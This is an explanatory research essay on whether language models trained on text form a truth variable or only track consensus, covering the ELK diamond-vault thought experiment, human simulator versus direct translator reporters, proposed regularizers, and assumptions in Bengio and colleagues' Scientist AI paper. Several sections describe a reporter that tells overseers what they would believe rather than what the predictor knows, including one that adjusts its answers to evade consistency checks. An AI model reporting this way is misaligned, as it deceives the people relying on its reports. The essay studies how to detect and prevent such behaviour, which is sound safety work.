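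Language models may work in a similar way. In an Alignment Forum essay that he calls partly speculative, Owain Evans suggests that a model answering without step-by-step reasoning aggregates many human answers, giving more weight to those that are relevant and come from sources that look reliable. In the simplest version, the answer is a weighted majority vote of the training documents. Evans notes that this version can't be quite right, because models can solve simple maths problems they have never seen. He also expects aggregation to fail when nearly all the human answers share a bias.

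### When every source makes the same mistake

Suppose the sources are systematically wrong on 50 of the 1,000 claims. Each source gives the false answer 80% of the time on those 50 and the true answer 80% of the time on the other 950. A consensus variable predicts all the answers exactly as well as before, so the total is still 8,209 bits.

If the model's only hidden bit were the true answer, the model would predict the sources' answers less well. Each source would match the bit on 77% of the claims instead of 80%. Encoding the ten answers to a claim would take 7.78 bits once the hidden bit is known, instead of 7.22, which adds about 560 bits in total. Fitting this model to the answers would therefore push its hidden bit towards the consensus, even if its designer had labelled the bit "true". The model also assumes that the sources make mistakes independently. This holds if we mark their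 answers against the consensus, but not if we mark them against the truth, because then the mistakes bunch together on the same 50 claims.

To represent the truth without losing accuracy, a model can keep the consensus bit and mark the claims on which the consensus is wrong. Marking 5% of 1,000 claims costs about

1,000 × (−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95) ≈ 286 bits.

| Model | What it stores for each claim | Total cost of the answers |
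|---|---|---|
| Separate assertions | nothing that the sources share | 10,050 |
| Consensus | the answer that sources tend to give | 8,209 |
| Truth and consensus | the same, and whether that answer is wrong | 8,495 |

The marks add 286 bits without improving predictions of what people assert. Recording only that the consensus is wrong 5% of the time takes one parameter, or about 5 bits. But then the model doesn't specify which claims are wrong, so it will assign about 95% probability to every clear consensus, including the 50 wrong ones.

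More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) show that people can give the same votes, with the same confidence, whether the majority is right or wrong. They describe two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. On both, two thirds of people vote yes, with yes voters 2/3 confident in their answer and no voters 5/6 confident. The correct answer is no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia. Even perfectly rational voters could produce these numbers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can always find the right answer.

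Their solution is to ask people both for their own answer and for how they expect others to answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to get it wrong, while people who believe it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The predicted share of yes votes is therefore higher than the actual share, so the method chooses no. Across 490 questions, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Text contains some information of this kind, such as when somebody writes that most people think the capital is Philadelphia. Keeping truth and consensus apart may help a model predict such sentences.

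The other way to make a truth variable save bits is to include data that depend directly on the truth. Suppose somebody measures the right answer to every claim. A model with only the consensus variable would predict each measurement from the consensus and need about 0.33 bits per claim, or 326 bits in total, to encode the results. A truth variable can't reduce this, because nothing before the first measurement shows which consensus answers are wrong. But if somebody then measures everything again, the consensus model needs another 326 bits, while a model that stored the truth after the first measurement needs almost none. A truth variable therefore saves bits only when it explains more than one observation, just as a consensus variable saves bits only when there is more than one source.

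### What makes a truth variable worth its cost?

One argument for a truth variable is that a single fact explains what many speakers say. In the example, the shared bit does save a lot compared with coding each speaker's statements separately, but it saves just as much if it stands for consensus rather than truth.

A better argument is that facts predict one another. The claims in the example were unrelated, so the model had to list the 50 exceptions. In reality, whether people can see an object from the Moon follows from its width, its distance and the sharpness of the human eye. If a model could work out the right answer to all 1,000 claims from such facts, it would no longer need the list, and it could predict the consensus from the truth in 95% of cases. The ten sources' answers would then take about 7,480 bits instead of 8,154, so a truth variable would be worth having if everything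 needed to work out the right answers took fewer than the roughly 670 bits saved. If the model already uses the facts about width and distance for something else, it could need few extra bits.

This advantage is smaller if popular beliefs also predict one another. People who think the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may think the same of other famous structures, and a model could learn this pattern without learning any physics. Facts have the advantage only where they predict assertions more accurately, or more simply, than other assertions do.

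However, a model has to represent the speakers anyway, because a model of the facts alone would wrongly predict that a travel guide is right about the wall. So a truth variable is an addition to most of what a consensus model contains.

Popular errors can also follow simple rules. If all 50 errors concerned things that are supposedly visible from space, a short rule could replace the 286 bits of marks showing where truth and consensus differ. But a consensus model could use the same rule to predict the errors without representing the truth. There is some evidence that models can learn a regular error as easily as the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers on maths problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, and found that they mostly did not favour the correct ones when the errors followed a single rule.

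Many claims have few independent sources, even if a lot of people repeat them. Suppose that nine of the ten sources copied the first. The first source's answers would take 1,000 bits to send, and the others' almost none. A shared bit would then save nearly 9,000 bits compared with separate coding, far more than it saved with independent sources. Yet the bit would only record what one source said, and it would be wrong on 20% of the claims. The size of the saving doesn't measure how much evidence there is that a claim is true.

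Copying of this kind is common on the web. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared what 38 websites reported about flights, including departure times and gates. The sites were right 80% of the time on average, and about twelve of them covered each item. If ten independent sources, each right 80% of the time, voted on yes-or-no claims, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The most common value in the flight data was right only 86.4% of the time, partly because some sites had copied wrong values from others. Keeping only one site from each group of copiers raised the figure to 92.7%. The comparison with independent voters is rough, because the sites differed in accuracy and could report more than two values.

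The same study shows how hard it can be to get data that depend directly on the truth. Li and colleagues couldn't watch the flights leave, so they used the airlines' own websites as the standard. They also studied stock prices, where the standard was a vote among five well-known financial websites, so their measure of truth was itself a consensus.

Some of these points follow from arithmetic. With only one source, storing a hidden bit for the truth of each claim never shortens the total description, and if the claims are unrelated, marking the truth separately can't improve the prediction of assertions. The other points are empirical. They depend on how many independent sources a typical claim in the training text has, how often those sources share an error, how regular the errors are, and how much of the text depends on the facts in ways that the consensus doesn't already predict. It is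 also unclear whether neural networks favour shorter descriptions at all, since Krestnikov found that making a false rule longer did not make his models favour the correct answers more.

The choice between "people say X" and "X is true and people report it" is therefore a choice among three models, which represent separate assertions, consensus, or both consensus and truth. When claims have several sources, compression strongly favors the last two models over separate assertions, because the saving from a shared variable grows with every claim. It gives only a weak reason to choose between those two. In the example, representing truth as well as consensus takes 286 more bits if the claims stand alone, but it could save several hundred bits if they are connected to other facts.

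## Is a human simulator simpler than a direct translator?

A model that has learned what is true can still answer questions with what people would say. To answer truthfully, it has to find the relevant facts in its own representation and express them in terms that people use, and imitating a person might be simpler. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* which of these a network would learn to do. In this setting, the model has already formed a truth variable because it needed one to predict well, so the only complexity that matters is that of using the variable to answer questions.

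### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

In a thought experiment, a vault protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks and other devices in sequences too complicated for the owner to follow. The system's core is a *predictor*, a network that takes the first part of a camera's video and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to the owner.

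The video looks good to the owner if the diamond stays safe, but it also looks good if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor almost certainly had to represent the picture in some form. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is how to train the system to reveal such facts.

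The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a component that receives the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can't label situations they don't understand, so they train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer and hope that it will also answer correctly in the others.

To see how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with *Bayes nets*, which are diagrams like the truth diagram, with a probability for each value of a variable given the variables that point to it. The human's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A *direct translator* searches these points for the diamond and picks the value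 in the human's net that matches its position. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief. If a picture of the diamond hides an empty pedestal and the question is whether the diamond is in the vault, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. The simulator is a case of collapse in the answer, because the predictor does represent the theft.

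### Why the training answers can't decide between them

If the people who label the training questions are always right, both reporters have the same loss, like the two policies available to Friedl and colleagues' code-checking agent. The reporter with the shorter description then has the lower total length in the two-part code.

As in that case, predictable mistakes in the labels favor the simulator. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people label 10,000 situations and get 1% of them wrong in ways that a good model of the labellers would predict. The simulator reproduces the mistakes, while the translator needs about 808 extra bits to encode them. The translator still has the lower total if its description is more than about 808 bits shorter than the simulator's. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, the difference would have to be more than about 8,080 bits. Christiano and colleagues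 mostly set such mistakes aside. They think people could make them rare, for example by penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong. They also think a strong enough bias towards the translator would outweigh the rest.

Harder training questions also help only to a limited extent. Someone could operate the vault, deliberately trick the camera and then label the result, and they would know more than a person who only watches. If a watcher wouldn't think of that trick, a simulator of the watcher would get the label wrong. But a better simulator could check for every trick that people know. It would then match every label and still miss a trick that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might learn from data more efficiently than people learn from assistants.

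Christiano and colleagues therefore look at *regularizers*, penalties added to the training loss for some property of the network, such as its size. They want a regularizer that penalizes the simulator more than the translator. They propose a way of training and then look for any coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. So when they reject a regularizer, they are claiming that the simulator could get the smaller penalty for some possible predictor, not that it does in ordinary networks. They even find it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions alone would produce an honest reporter, because translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer.

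### A model of a person or a dictionary

The first penalty they consider, on complexity (the length of the reporter's description), seems to favor the translator. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person understands the world, a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, and a way to get the video out of the predictor. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. It doesn't have to store how the concepts are related, for instance that diamonds stay where they are unless somebody moves them.

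This advantage is larger if the reporter has to answer only one kind of question. The translator needs definitions of only a few concepts to answer questions about where the diamond is. The simulator still needs the whole human model, because anything in the video might affect what the person believes.

Let S be the length of the simulator's description and T(P) the length of the translator's description for a predictor P. The penalty favors the translator as long as

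T(P) < S.

In the counterexample, S depends on the human, while T(P) can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translator has to define which of them are people. If it represents only molecules, the translator must also define which arrangements of molecules form a solid body. A predictor that works with atoms needs another layer of definitions, and one that works with fields needs yet another. Each layer may make T(P) longer while S stays the same, so with enough layers the simulator becomes shorter than the translator.

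They admit that this example isn't very realistic, and that the layers would run out because the physical world has finite complexity. They worry more about predictors whose internal concepts don't correspond neatly to human ones at any level.

Their more exact example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change at each step according to three fixed rules. People in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid. They have learned that certain objects exist and how they behave, for example that one kind moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell, so the translator must store an object's exact pattern of cells to recognise it, while the simulator only has to store how the object behaves. A *glider*, the best-known object that moves diagonally, fits into a square of 3 × 3 cells, so 9 bits are enough to store its pattern. An object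 that fills 100 × 100 cells could need 10,000 bits, even if "moves diagonally" still describes its behaviour. The difference would be smaller if the large pattern were regular enough to compress.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that the simulator need not aim to please people. "Find the answer" may be a simpler rule than "find what a person would answer", which adds a step. According to the essay, the problem is that a reporter may work out its own answer from the predictor's inputs instead of reading the answer from the predictor. Imitating human reasoning is only one way to do this, and the other ways would also fail on questions too hard for people. If this is right, the translator must be simpler than every such reporter that fits the training answers, and some of these may be simpler than a faithful copy of a person.

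The simulator's added complexity may also be less than S. A predictor of a world with people in it already needs a model of how they think, and a reporter could reuse that model instead of storing its own. Christiano and colleagues pay little attention to this possibility because their counterexample works without it, and they expect that merely preventing this reuse would leave the main problem unsolved.

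### Does the translator's cost have a limit?

In forum discussions of the report, readers questioned whether T(P) can really grow without limit while S stays fixed.

One argument is that the predictor's complexity limits the translator's. If a fact counts as known only when the predictor uses it to make better predictions, the predictor must already largely represent that fact. The complexity needed to read it out should then be at most the predictor's complexity plus an amount that depends on the human's concepts.

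This argument limits the translator's complexity relative to the predictor's, but the simulator can still be simpler. Suppose the translator always has 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. A billion-bit predictor would need a million-bit translator, and a trillion-bit predictor would need a billion-bit translator. A simulator of fixed size would be simpler than the translator once the predictor was large enough.

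The limit also depends on a strict definition of knowledge. A predictor might represent where the diamond is and where the walls of the vault are without computing whether the diamond is inside the walls. The reporter would have to do that calculation itself, and other questions could require much longer ones. If we count only facts that improve the predictions, then once a screen blocks the camera, what happens behind it may no longer count as known, even though this is what the owner wants to ask about. Limiting the questions may be more practical. We can break any particular question that people could answer in principle into simpler ones, and the total complexity of answering those gives an upper limit on the complexity of an honest answer.

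Another argument is that S grows too. The relevant simulator imitates a person who has had as much help from AI systems as the training budget allows. A larger budget allows for a larger predictor and better assistants, so the person understands more and the simulator must be more complex. This weakens the counterexample, but there may be an upper limit on the complexity of what people can understand, however good their assistants are. The assistants might also share most of their parameters with the predictor, in which case simulating what they teach people would add little to the total description.

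Many entrants in an early 2022 contest for solutions to ELK also relied on AI assistance. The contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The center, which had published the original report, replied that its human simulator already represents a person at the end of a long chain of AI helpers who train further helpers. It accepts that such a person may be too complex or too slow to simulate, or may be right about everything, but says that showing this would require a new argument.

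### A penalty on computation time

Christiano and colleagues next consider penalizing the reporter for the time it takes to compute an answer. Even to answer a single question, the simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the whole video, while the translator might only have to look up a variable.

The predictor's size is also a problem. If its net has 10¹³ variables and the answer depends on a large share of them, just reading those variables could take longer than simulating a person.

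However, the predictor has already done the difficult work of inferring what happened, and the translator can reuse the result. This advantage may grow with the predictor. The simulator has to make its own inferences with the human's net, and it can't do this perfectly in a world that contains, for example, encrypted messages, so more computation would improve its answers. If the training questions are hard enough, a translator could therefore reach the same accuracy in less time.

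But the training questions may not be hard enough. If a fixed amount of computation is enough to predict what a person would say about each of them, the simulator's computation stops growing, and translation becomes slower than simulation once the predictor is large enough. Adding extremely hard questions doesn't necessarily help. The predictor may be unable to decrypt an encrypted message, for example, and then neither reporter gets the answer right. The training set would need questions that are hard to answer by human reasoning but easy to answer from what the predictor has already computed. Translation would also have to save more time than any other improvement to the simulator.

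Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever training set would meet these conditions. They write that this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones, including the one against the complexity penalty. They would also accept a weaker result in which the fastest reporter contains a direct translator, because finding any task that requires translation may be the hardest step.

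### Answering before the video is finished

A variant of the time penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things, with the predicted video coming last. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has predicted whether the screen will rip, because this determines what the owner will believe.

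One could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation the predictor needs to produce the variables the reporter reads. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the inputs and recomputing everything else.

This penalty fails when it becomes clear what people will believe before it becomes clear what is true. Imagine a thief who first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, it is clear that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds a good argument either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the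 network may learn it, and the reporter would then answer "safe" even when the thief has stolen the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues still think that the penalties on computation give the translator a meaningful advantage, because the penalties may force even a dishonest reporter to do some translation internally. People could then try to isolate the translation and discard the shortcuts. The researchers consider it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better versions of the penalties would typically have this effect.

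Several contestants suggested limiting how many of the predictor's internal values the reporter can read. The Alignment Research Center notes that if the reporter chooses the values as it goes along, nearly the same counterexample applies, because it may take fewer values to determine what people will believe than what is true. If the reporter always reads the same few values for a given question, it may miss the answer, because a predictor could store the same kind of fact in different places at different times.

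Others proposed first compressing the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer many questions but too little to reconstruct the video. The shortest such code might record what a person would believe about those questions, including their mistakes, and discard everything that means nothing to people. The Alignment Research Center is unsure whether a network could compute such a code efficiently, and expects that in practice the best compressor would translate the predictor's state directly in some places and simulate a person in others.

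### A dictionary fits only one language

The translator might decide whether the diamond is in the room by testing whether variables 38 and 187 in the predictor are equal. It would produce nonsense if connected to a different predictor. The simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

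They justify this by the total description length of the predictor and the reporter. Because the translator fits so few predictors, it contains information about the right one, which the predictor's own description can then leave out. The total is

L(P) + L(R) − (bits about P that R makes unnecessary),

where L(P) and L(R) are the lengths of the predictor and the reporter. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the translator takes 50,000 bits, and that the simulator takes 20,000 and contains no information about the predictor.

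| Predictor | Bits the translator saves | Total with translator | Total with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex (1,000,000 bits) | 40,000 | 1,010,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Simple (10,000 bits) | at most 10,000 | at least 50,000 | 30,000 |

The translator can't save more bits than it takes to describe the predictor, so it can't make up for its extra 30,000 bits if the predictor's description is shorter than that. A predictor with a short description can still be enormous, because a few physical laws may govern a vast number of atoms.

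A simulator could also avoid the penalty by memorising the predictor and giving nonsensical answers when connected to a different one, so that it works with only one predictor. This would lengthen the simulator's description by the number of bits needed to memorise the predictor, which is small if the predictor is simple.

Christiano and colleagues say the question isn't completely settled, because a predictor also has to describe the world's initial state, including the people in it, and that description can't be very simple. They see significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which appears to be typical.

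A refinement from the forum discussions measures complexity by the number of logic gates in a circuit that performs the computation. Let c(T), c(S) and c(P) be the gates in the translator, the simulator and the predictor, and c(h) the gates in the part of the predictor that models people. The simulator would work with a predictor that contained only this part, so it provides no information about the rest. The translator should need the whole predictor. If each reporter pays for the gates about which it provides no information, the translator is cheaper when

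c(T) < c(S) + c(P) − c(h).

Without this penalty, the translator would have to satisfy the stricter condition c(T) < c(S). Memorising individual gates doesn't help the simulator, because checking a gate takes at least one additional gate. An efficient test might check many gates at once, though such a test looks hard to construct. The new measure is more favourable to the translator, but it still favours the simulator if the translator's circuit is large enough compared with the predictor's.

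### Comparing answers across situations

Another approach is to look for inconsistencies between the reporter's answers in different situations. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but people can see the camera tampering in only one of them. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, it is probably simulating a person.

Correlations between answers can also reveal a simulator. Christiano and colleagues imagine a plan that repeatedly reads one location in the computer's memory. The predictor gives this a 49% chance of successfully tampering with the camera, whereas a person would give it 1%. The predictor and the person both give the vault a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe about 50% of the time. When it does look safe, a person considers tampering and a successful defence about equally likely, so the simulator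 reports each about 25% of the time overall. It almost never reports both, although independent events with these frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, without this negative correlation.

A more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to hide the suspicious correlation. It would need to correct for the direction in which people's expectations are wrong, and finding that direction seems to require running the predictor on many situations. But a model twice the size of the human's might reveal enough of these errors, and running it many times would take almost no compute compared with running a predictor a trillion times the size of the human's model.

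Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. But they describe their argument as very far from watertight. The reporter has no information about which of exponentially many other situations people will compare with the current one, so answering honestly might be the easiest way to stay consistent.

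### Growing the translator in small steps

Some of the winning contest entries allowed for the possibility that the final translator might be very complex, and proposed reaching it in small steps. They would train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each, and penalize only the change from one reporter to the next. For the simplest predictor, a translator may be simpler than a simulator. After that, each update to the translator may be a smaller change than replacing it with a simulator, even if the final translator would be much more complex to build from scratch.

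The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may acquire a new way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, it might at first track gliders and other objects, and later also track individual cells and average the two predictions. The translator would immediately need a full set of definitions for the cells, even if the predictions from cells had little weight at first. Adding a human simulator just for the cells may be simpler than adding those definitions. The reporter would then answer truthfully about some facts and not about others, depending on how the predictor represented them.

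Christiano and colleagues would still use the penalties in practice, despite these counterexamples. If they suddenly had to deal with a powerful AI system, they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter warned of tampering. They reason that a reporter is probably not simulating a person if it gives a warning that no person would have given. This approach works only if training doesn't reward reporters for giving alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another, and if at least one reporter detects the problem.

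## Does the comparison carry over to a model trained on text?

The predictor in the vault example has to keep track of the diamond because the video depends on it. A model trained on text gets no video and can only infer facts from what people write. To predict their writing, it needs a detailed model of how people think. A human simulator therefore becomes much simpler to add, and there may be no truth variable for a direct translator to translate.

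### The two settings side by side

| | Predictor in the vault | Model trained on text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Video and actions, which depend on where the diamond is | Mostly assertions, which depend on what people believe and want to say |
| Truth variable | Exists by assumption | May never form |
| What training selects | A reporter for a finished predictor | The predictor and its way of answering, together |
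| Model of human thought | The simulator must contain it or find it | Already a large part of the predictor |
| Concepts | Possibly very unlike human ones | Largely the ones people write with |
| Possible failure | Collapse in the answer | Collapse in the answer or in the representation |

Text is already in human terms, and the network is trained to work out what a person would write next. So S, the length of the simulator's description, shrinks to the number of bits needed to point to this existing computation and specify whose opinion to give. Picking one of 1,000 kinds of speaker takes about 10 bits.

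The penalty on circuit size also helps the translator less. The translator's advantage under that penalty was the size of the part of the predictor that doesn't model people, and in a text predictor that part could be small.

The translator's description should get shorter too. In the vault, T(P) could keep growing because the predictor might represent the world as molecules or fields, but a network that predicts text benefits from using the concepts in the text. If it has a variable for whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the translator may need only a short pointer to that variable.

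However, the truth variable is no longer free. In the vault, the predictor needed it to predict the video. In a text model, the variable has to justify its cost by improving predictions of what people say or of the few facts that somebody has verified. Let V be the net cost of representing truth as well as consensus. It was 286 bits for the unrelated claims in the example with ten sources, and it is negative if the variable saves bits on assertions alone. Let E be the extra bits needed to encode the verified facts if the model predicts them from consensus. If it is about equally easy to direct factual questions to either variable, representing truth gives the shorter total description when

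V < E.

Unlike in the vault, the outcome depends more on how often the verified facts contradict what people say than on how complex the translation is.

### A claim seen only as an assertion

Scientist AI is the closest match to the vault, because its training data include some answers that don't come from people's opinions. Contextualization puts verified observations in factual syntax and turns everything else into records of who said what. Fornasiere and colleagues propose limiting the public to questions in "fact mode", the syntax for verified facts. Most of the public's questions would probably concern claims that appear in the training data only as assertions.

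Suppose the data contain thousands of records of travel guides saying that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The data also contain measurements of the wall's width, the Moon's distance and the sharpness of human eyes, but no verified record of whether the wall is visible from the Moon. A user then enters the claim in factual syntax, and the network has to give the probability that it is true.

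The network could *read* a truth variable that it has inferred from all the data. A second component, the *Explainer*, generates statements that might bear on the question, such as "The wall is less than 20 metres wide." The network estimates how likely each statement is to be true, averages over the possibilities, and gives the claim a low probability. The travel guides hardly affect the result, because they would probably contain the claim whether or not it was true.

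Or the network could *relabel* consensus. It would predict what sources tend to agree on and give that as its answer to the factual question, so the claim about the wall would get a high probability. This rule fits every verified record on which the sources are right. Bengio and colleagues use the Earth orbiting the Sun as an example of a verified fact. Nearly every modern source agrees, so this record doesn't discourage relabelling.

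A wrong answer does not prove that a network is relabelling. Without other evidence about a claim, even a network with a sound truth variable should rely on a consensus that is usually right. The two kinds of network give different answers only when there is other evidence about the claim, such as the measurements here.

A network could also do both, depending on the topic. It might read a truth variable for instrument readings, which people seldom discuss, and relabel consensus as truth for topics on which everyone has an opinion. Its excellent answers about instruments would then wrongly suggest that it reports the truth on those other topics too.

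### Which examples tell the two apart?

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 verified facts about matters on which people have opinions, and the network could work out the right answers from other facts. If the consensus is wrong on 5% of them, a relabelling network needs about 2,860 extra bits to encode the exceptions. If it is wrong on 0.1%, the network needs only about 114. A truth variable that adds a net 500 bits would be worth having in the first case but not in the second. Adding more facts that everyone already believes would not make the truth variable more worthwhile.

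The most useful training examples are therefore popular errors that somebody has checked. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. Many people believe that switching to the remaining door makes no difference, but a computer simulation shows that switching wins two thirds of the time. The simulation's output comes from an executed computation, so it qualifies for factual syntax.

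A network could adapt to such examples by relabelling what experts say instead of what most people say. Only errors that experts share would then raise its loss, and these are harder to find. For instance, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid until the 1980s, when researchers found bacteria in the stomachs of most patients. Doctors have since written a great deal about the bacteria, so expert consensus now predicts the finding. Keeping the laboratory results but withholding the later articles could make the example useful again.

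The examples also have to cover the kinds of claims users ask about. Measurements, computations and proofs are plentiful in physics and mathematics but rare in history or politics. Without examples from history or politics, a network could learn to identify what is true in mathematics but still present the consensus as truth in history.

Mistakes in the rewriting could make relabelling the better strategy. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. If the rewriting procedure regularly marks textbook consensus as verified fact, then by analogy with their theorem about learnable mistakes, the network that best fits the data would predict what the procedure marks as fact, including its errors.

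*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related use of labels. A language model is trained on answers labeled with different levels of oversight quality, and is then asked for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. Similar labels could show a Scientist AI how thoroughly each claim has been checked. But the network would still have to extrapolate, and the top label could come to mean "what the most careful checker would say" instead of "true".

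Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests for a finished network, including paraphrases, entailments and pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use factual syntax. These tests vary in how well they can detect relabelling:

| Test | Network that reads truth | Network that relabels consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or translate the claim | Same answer | Same answer |
| Compare the claim with "a guide stated" the claim | Different answers | Also different, because it knows who said what |
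| Ask about what the claim entails | Consistent answers | Inconsistent where popular beliefs conflict |
| Add a relevant measurement | The answer changes | The answer changes only if people's opinions would |
| Ask about a popular error that other facts refute | Low probability | High probability |

In his talk, Bengio suggested testing whether the latent variables' meanings match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. This could reveal a variable with a bizarre meaning, but it is less likely to reveal one that tracks consensus because, by his own account, an ordinary language model only predicts how a person would respond.

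### What the paper assumes, argues and proves

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper by Bengio and colleagues, says that the system learns from human text by trying to explain it rather than imitate it. A network that explains text by what people believe would also fit this description. So the paper has to show that the explanations will involve facts, and that the variables in factual syntax will stand for those facts.

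Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that factual syntax may not generalize to areas where the network has rarely seen it. They reply that every assertion gives the network practice, because the Explainer must always include the truth of the asserted claim among the possible causes. A simple version could follow the truth diagram and predict each assertion by averaging over the cases where the claim is true and where it is false. If the network assigns the assertion a higher probability when the claim is true, training on the assertion correctly raises its estimate that the claim is true.

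But training also adjusts how the network's predictions of assertions depend on the variable, so it can change what the variable stands for. Training favors whatever meaning best predicts the assertions, and what people say depends more directly on their beliefs than on the facts. In the example with ten sources, using a hidden bit that stood for truth took about 560 more bits than using one that stood for consensus. The requirement ensures that the network has a variable with the right label and uses it, but if this is the only shared variable, training pushes it towards representing consensus.

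The Explainer may also propose other causes, such as "travel writers believe that the wall is visible". This variable could account for the assertions, so that the truth variable could match the measurements. The assertions would then be little evidence about the truth variable, except as far as the truth helps explain why people hold the belief. For the truth variable to be useful, the network would have to learn how facts lead to beliefs in different groups of people.

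Another objection in the paper is that some claims, such as "Red is the best color", may have no true answer. Bengio and colleagues would record only that somebody said this, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false. Sorting claims correctly is therefore important, because if a matter of taste is given a truth variable by mistake, the variable can track only opinion, and the network is trained to use factual syntax for opinions.

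The paper's preference for causal explanation rests on two assumptions. *Factual latent dominance* holds that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will typically give latent facts a central role in explaining the data. Bengio and colleagues offer three arguments for this:

- Facts cause beliefs, and beliefs cause assertions, so a model that includes the facts should predict the assertions better.
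- One fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain assertions in many contexts, while a model of assertions has to deal with each context separately.
- Facts constrain one another, whereas two people can contradict each other and both records will still be true.

The arguments about causes and contexts count against a model that treats each assertion separately, but a variable for consensus can simplify the model as much as a variable for truth, as in the example with ten sources. The argument about constraints is the strongest, because popular beliefs don't have to be consistent with the connections between facts.

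The assumption could also be true without preventing collapse. Bengio and colleagues count any property of the world other than a communication act as a factual variable, including people's mental states, so "most people believe that the wall is visible" is a factual variable. A causal model could satisfy the assumption by giving such beliefs the central role, while its variable for the wall's visibility copies them.

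The second assumption, *adequate natural language semantics*, is meant to rule this out. Under this assumption, a network with enough data and computation will not confidently exclude the intended meaning of a statement unless the data justify that. Bengio and colleagues note that existing language models understand language well, but that this doesn't guarantee that a factual variable means what it should. They expect the variable's many connections to paraphrases, contradictions, measurements and assertions to fix its meaning. They argue that, because the same words express both the fact and the content of the assertion, a single shared representation compresses the data best, and a variable with a different hidden meaning would need a longer description.

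Shared wording makes consensus easy to reuse as well. The network already represents the claim to predict who asserts it, and a rule that restates the usual answer as a factual statement could be very short. Of the connections listed, measurements are the most reliable way to separate truth from consensus, while paraphrases hardly help.

None of the paper's theorems shows that training prefers causal explanation to imitation. The paper does prove a result about overconfidence, assuming the network approaches the ideal posterior on the questions people will ask. For a chosen margin ρ, an answer counts as overconfident if the network is within ρ/2 of certainty while the ideal posterior is more than ρ away from it. With ρ = 0.1, an answer of 0.96 is overconfident when the posterior is 0.85. Overconfident answers differ from the posterior by more than ρ/2, so they become rare as the network approaches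 the posterior. The proof uses only the distance between the two numbers, so it would work equally well if both described a variable that tracked consensus.

Bengio and colleagues then claim that the predictor will be accurate, but they define accuracy to include interpreting statements correctly, and they get this part directly from the assumption about semantics. They acknowledge that these premises are assumptions and ask for empirical tests of them.

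### Simplicity in the target and in the training

Simplicity can affect the outcome in two places. The first is the ideal posterior, the target that training is supposed to approach. It depends on a prior over causal models, and Bengio and colleagues suggest one that favors short descriptions. Suppose two causal models predict the data equally well, but the one whose factual variables follow the truth is 286 bits longer than the one whose factual variables follow consensus. If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, the odds favor the consensus model by about 10⁸⁶ to 1. But if the longer model predicted the data 300 bits better, the odds would favor it by about 16,000 to 1.

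The data can change these odds only if the two models make different predictions about something observable. Bengio and colleagues give intentions and beliefs as examples of things nobody can observe directly. If two models differ only in their predictions about such variables, their odds stay at the prior odds, however much data there is.

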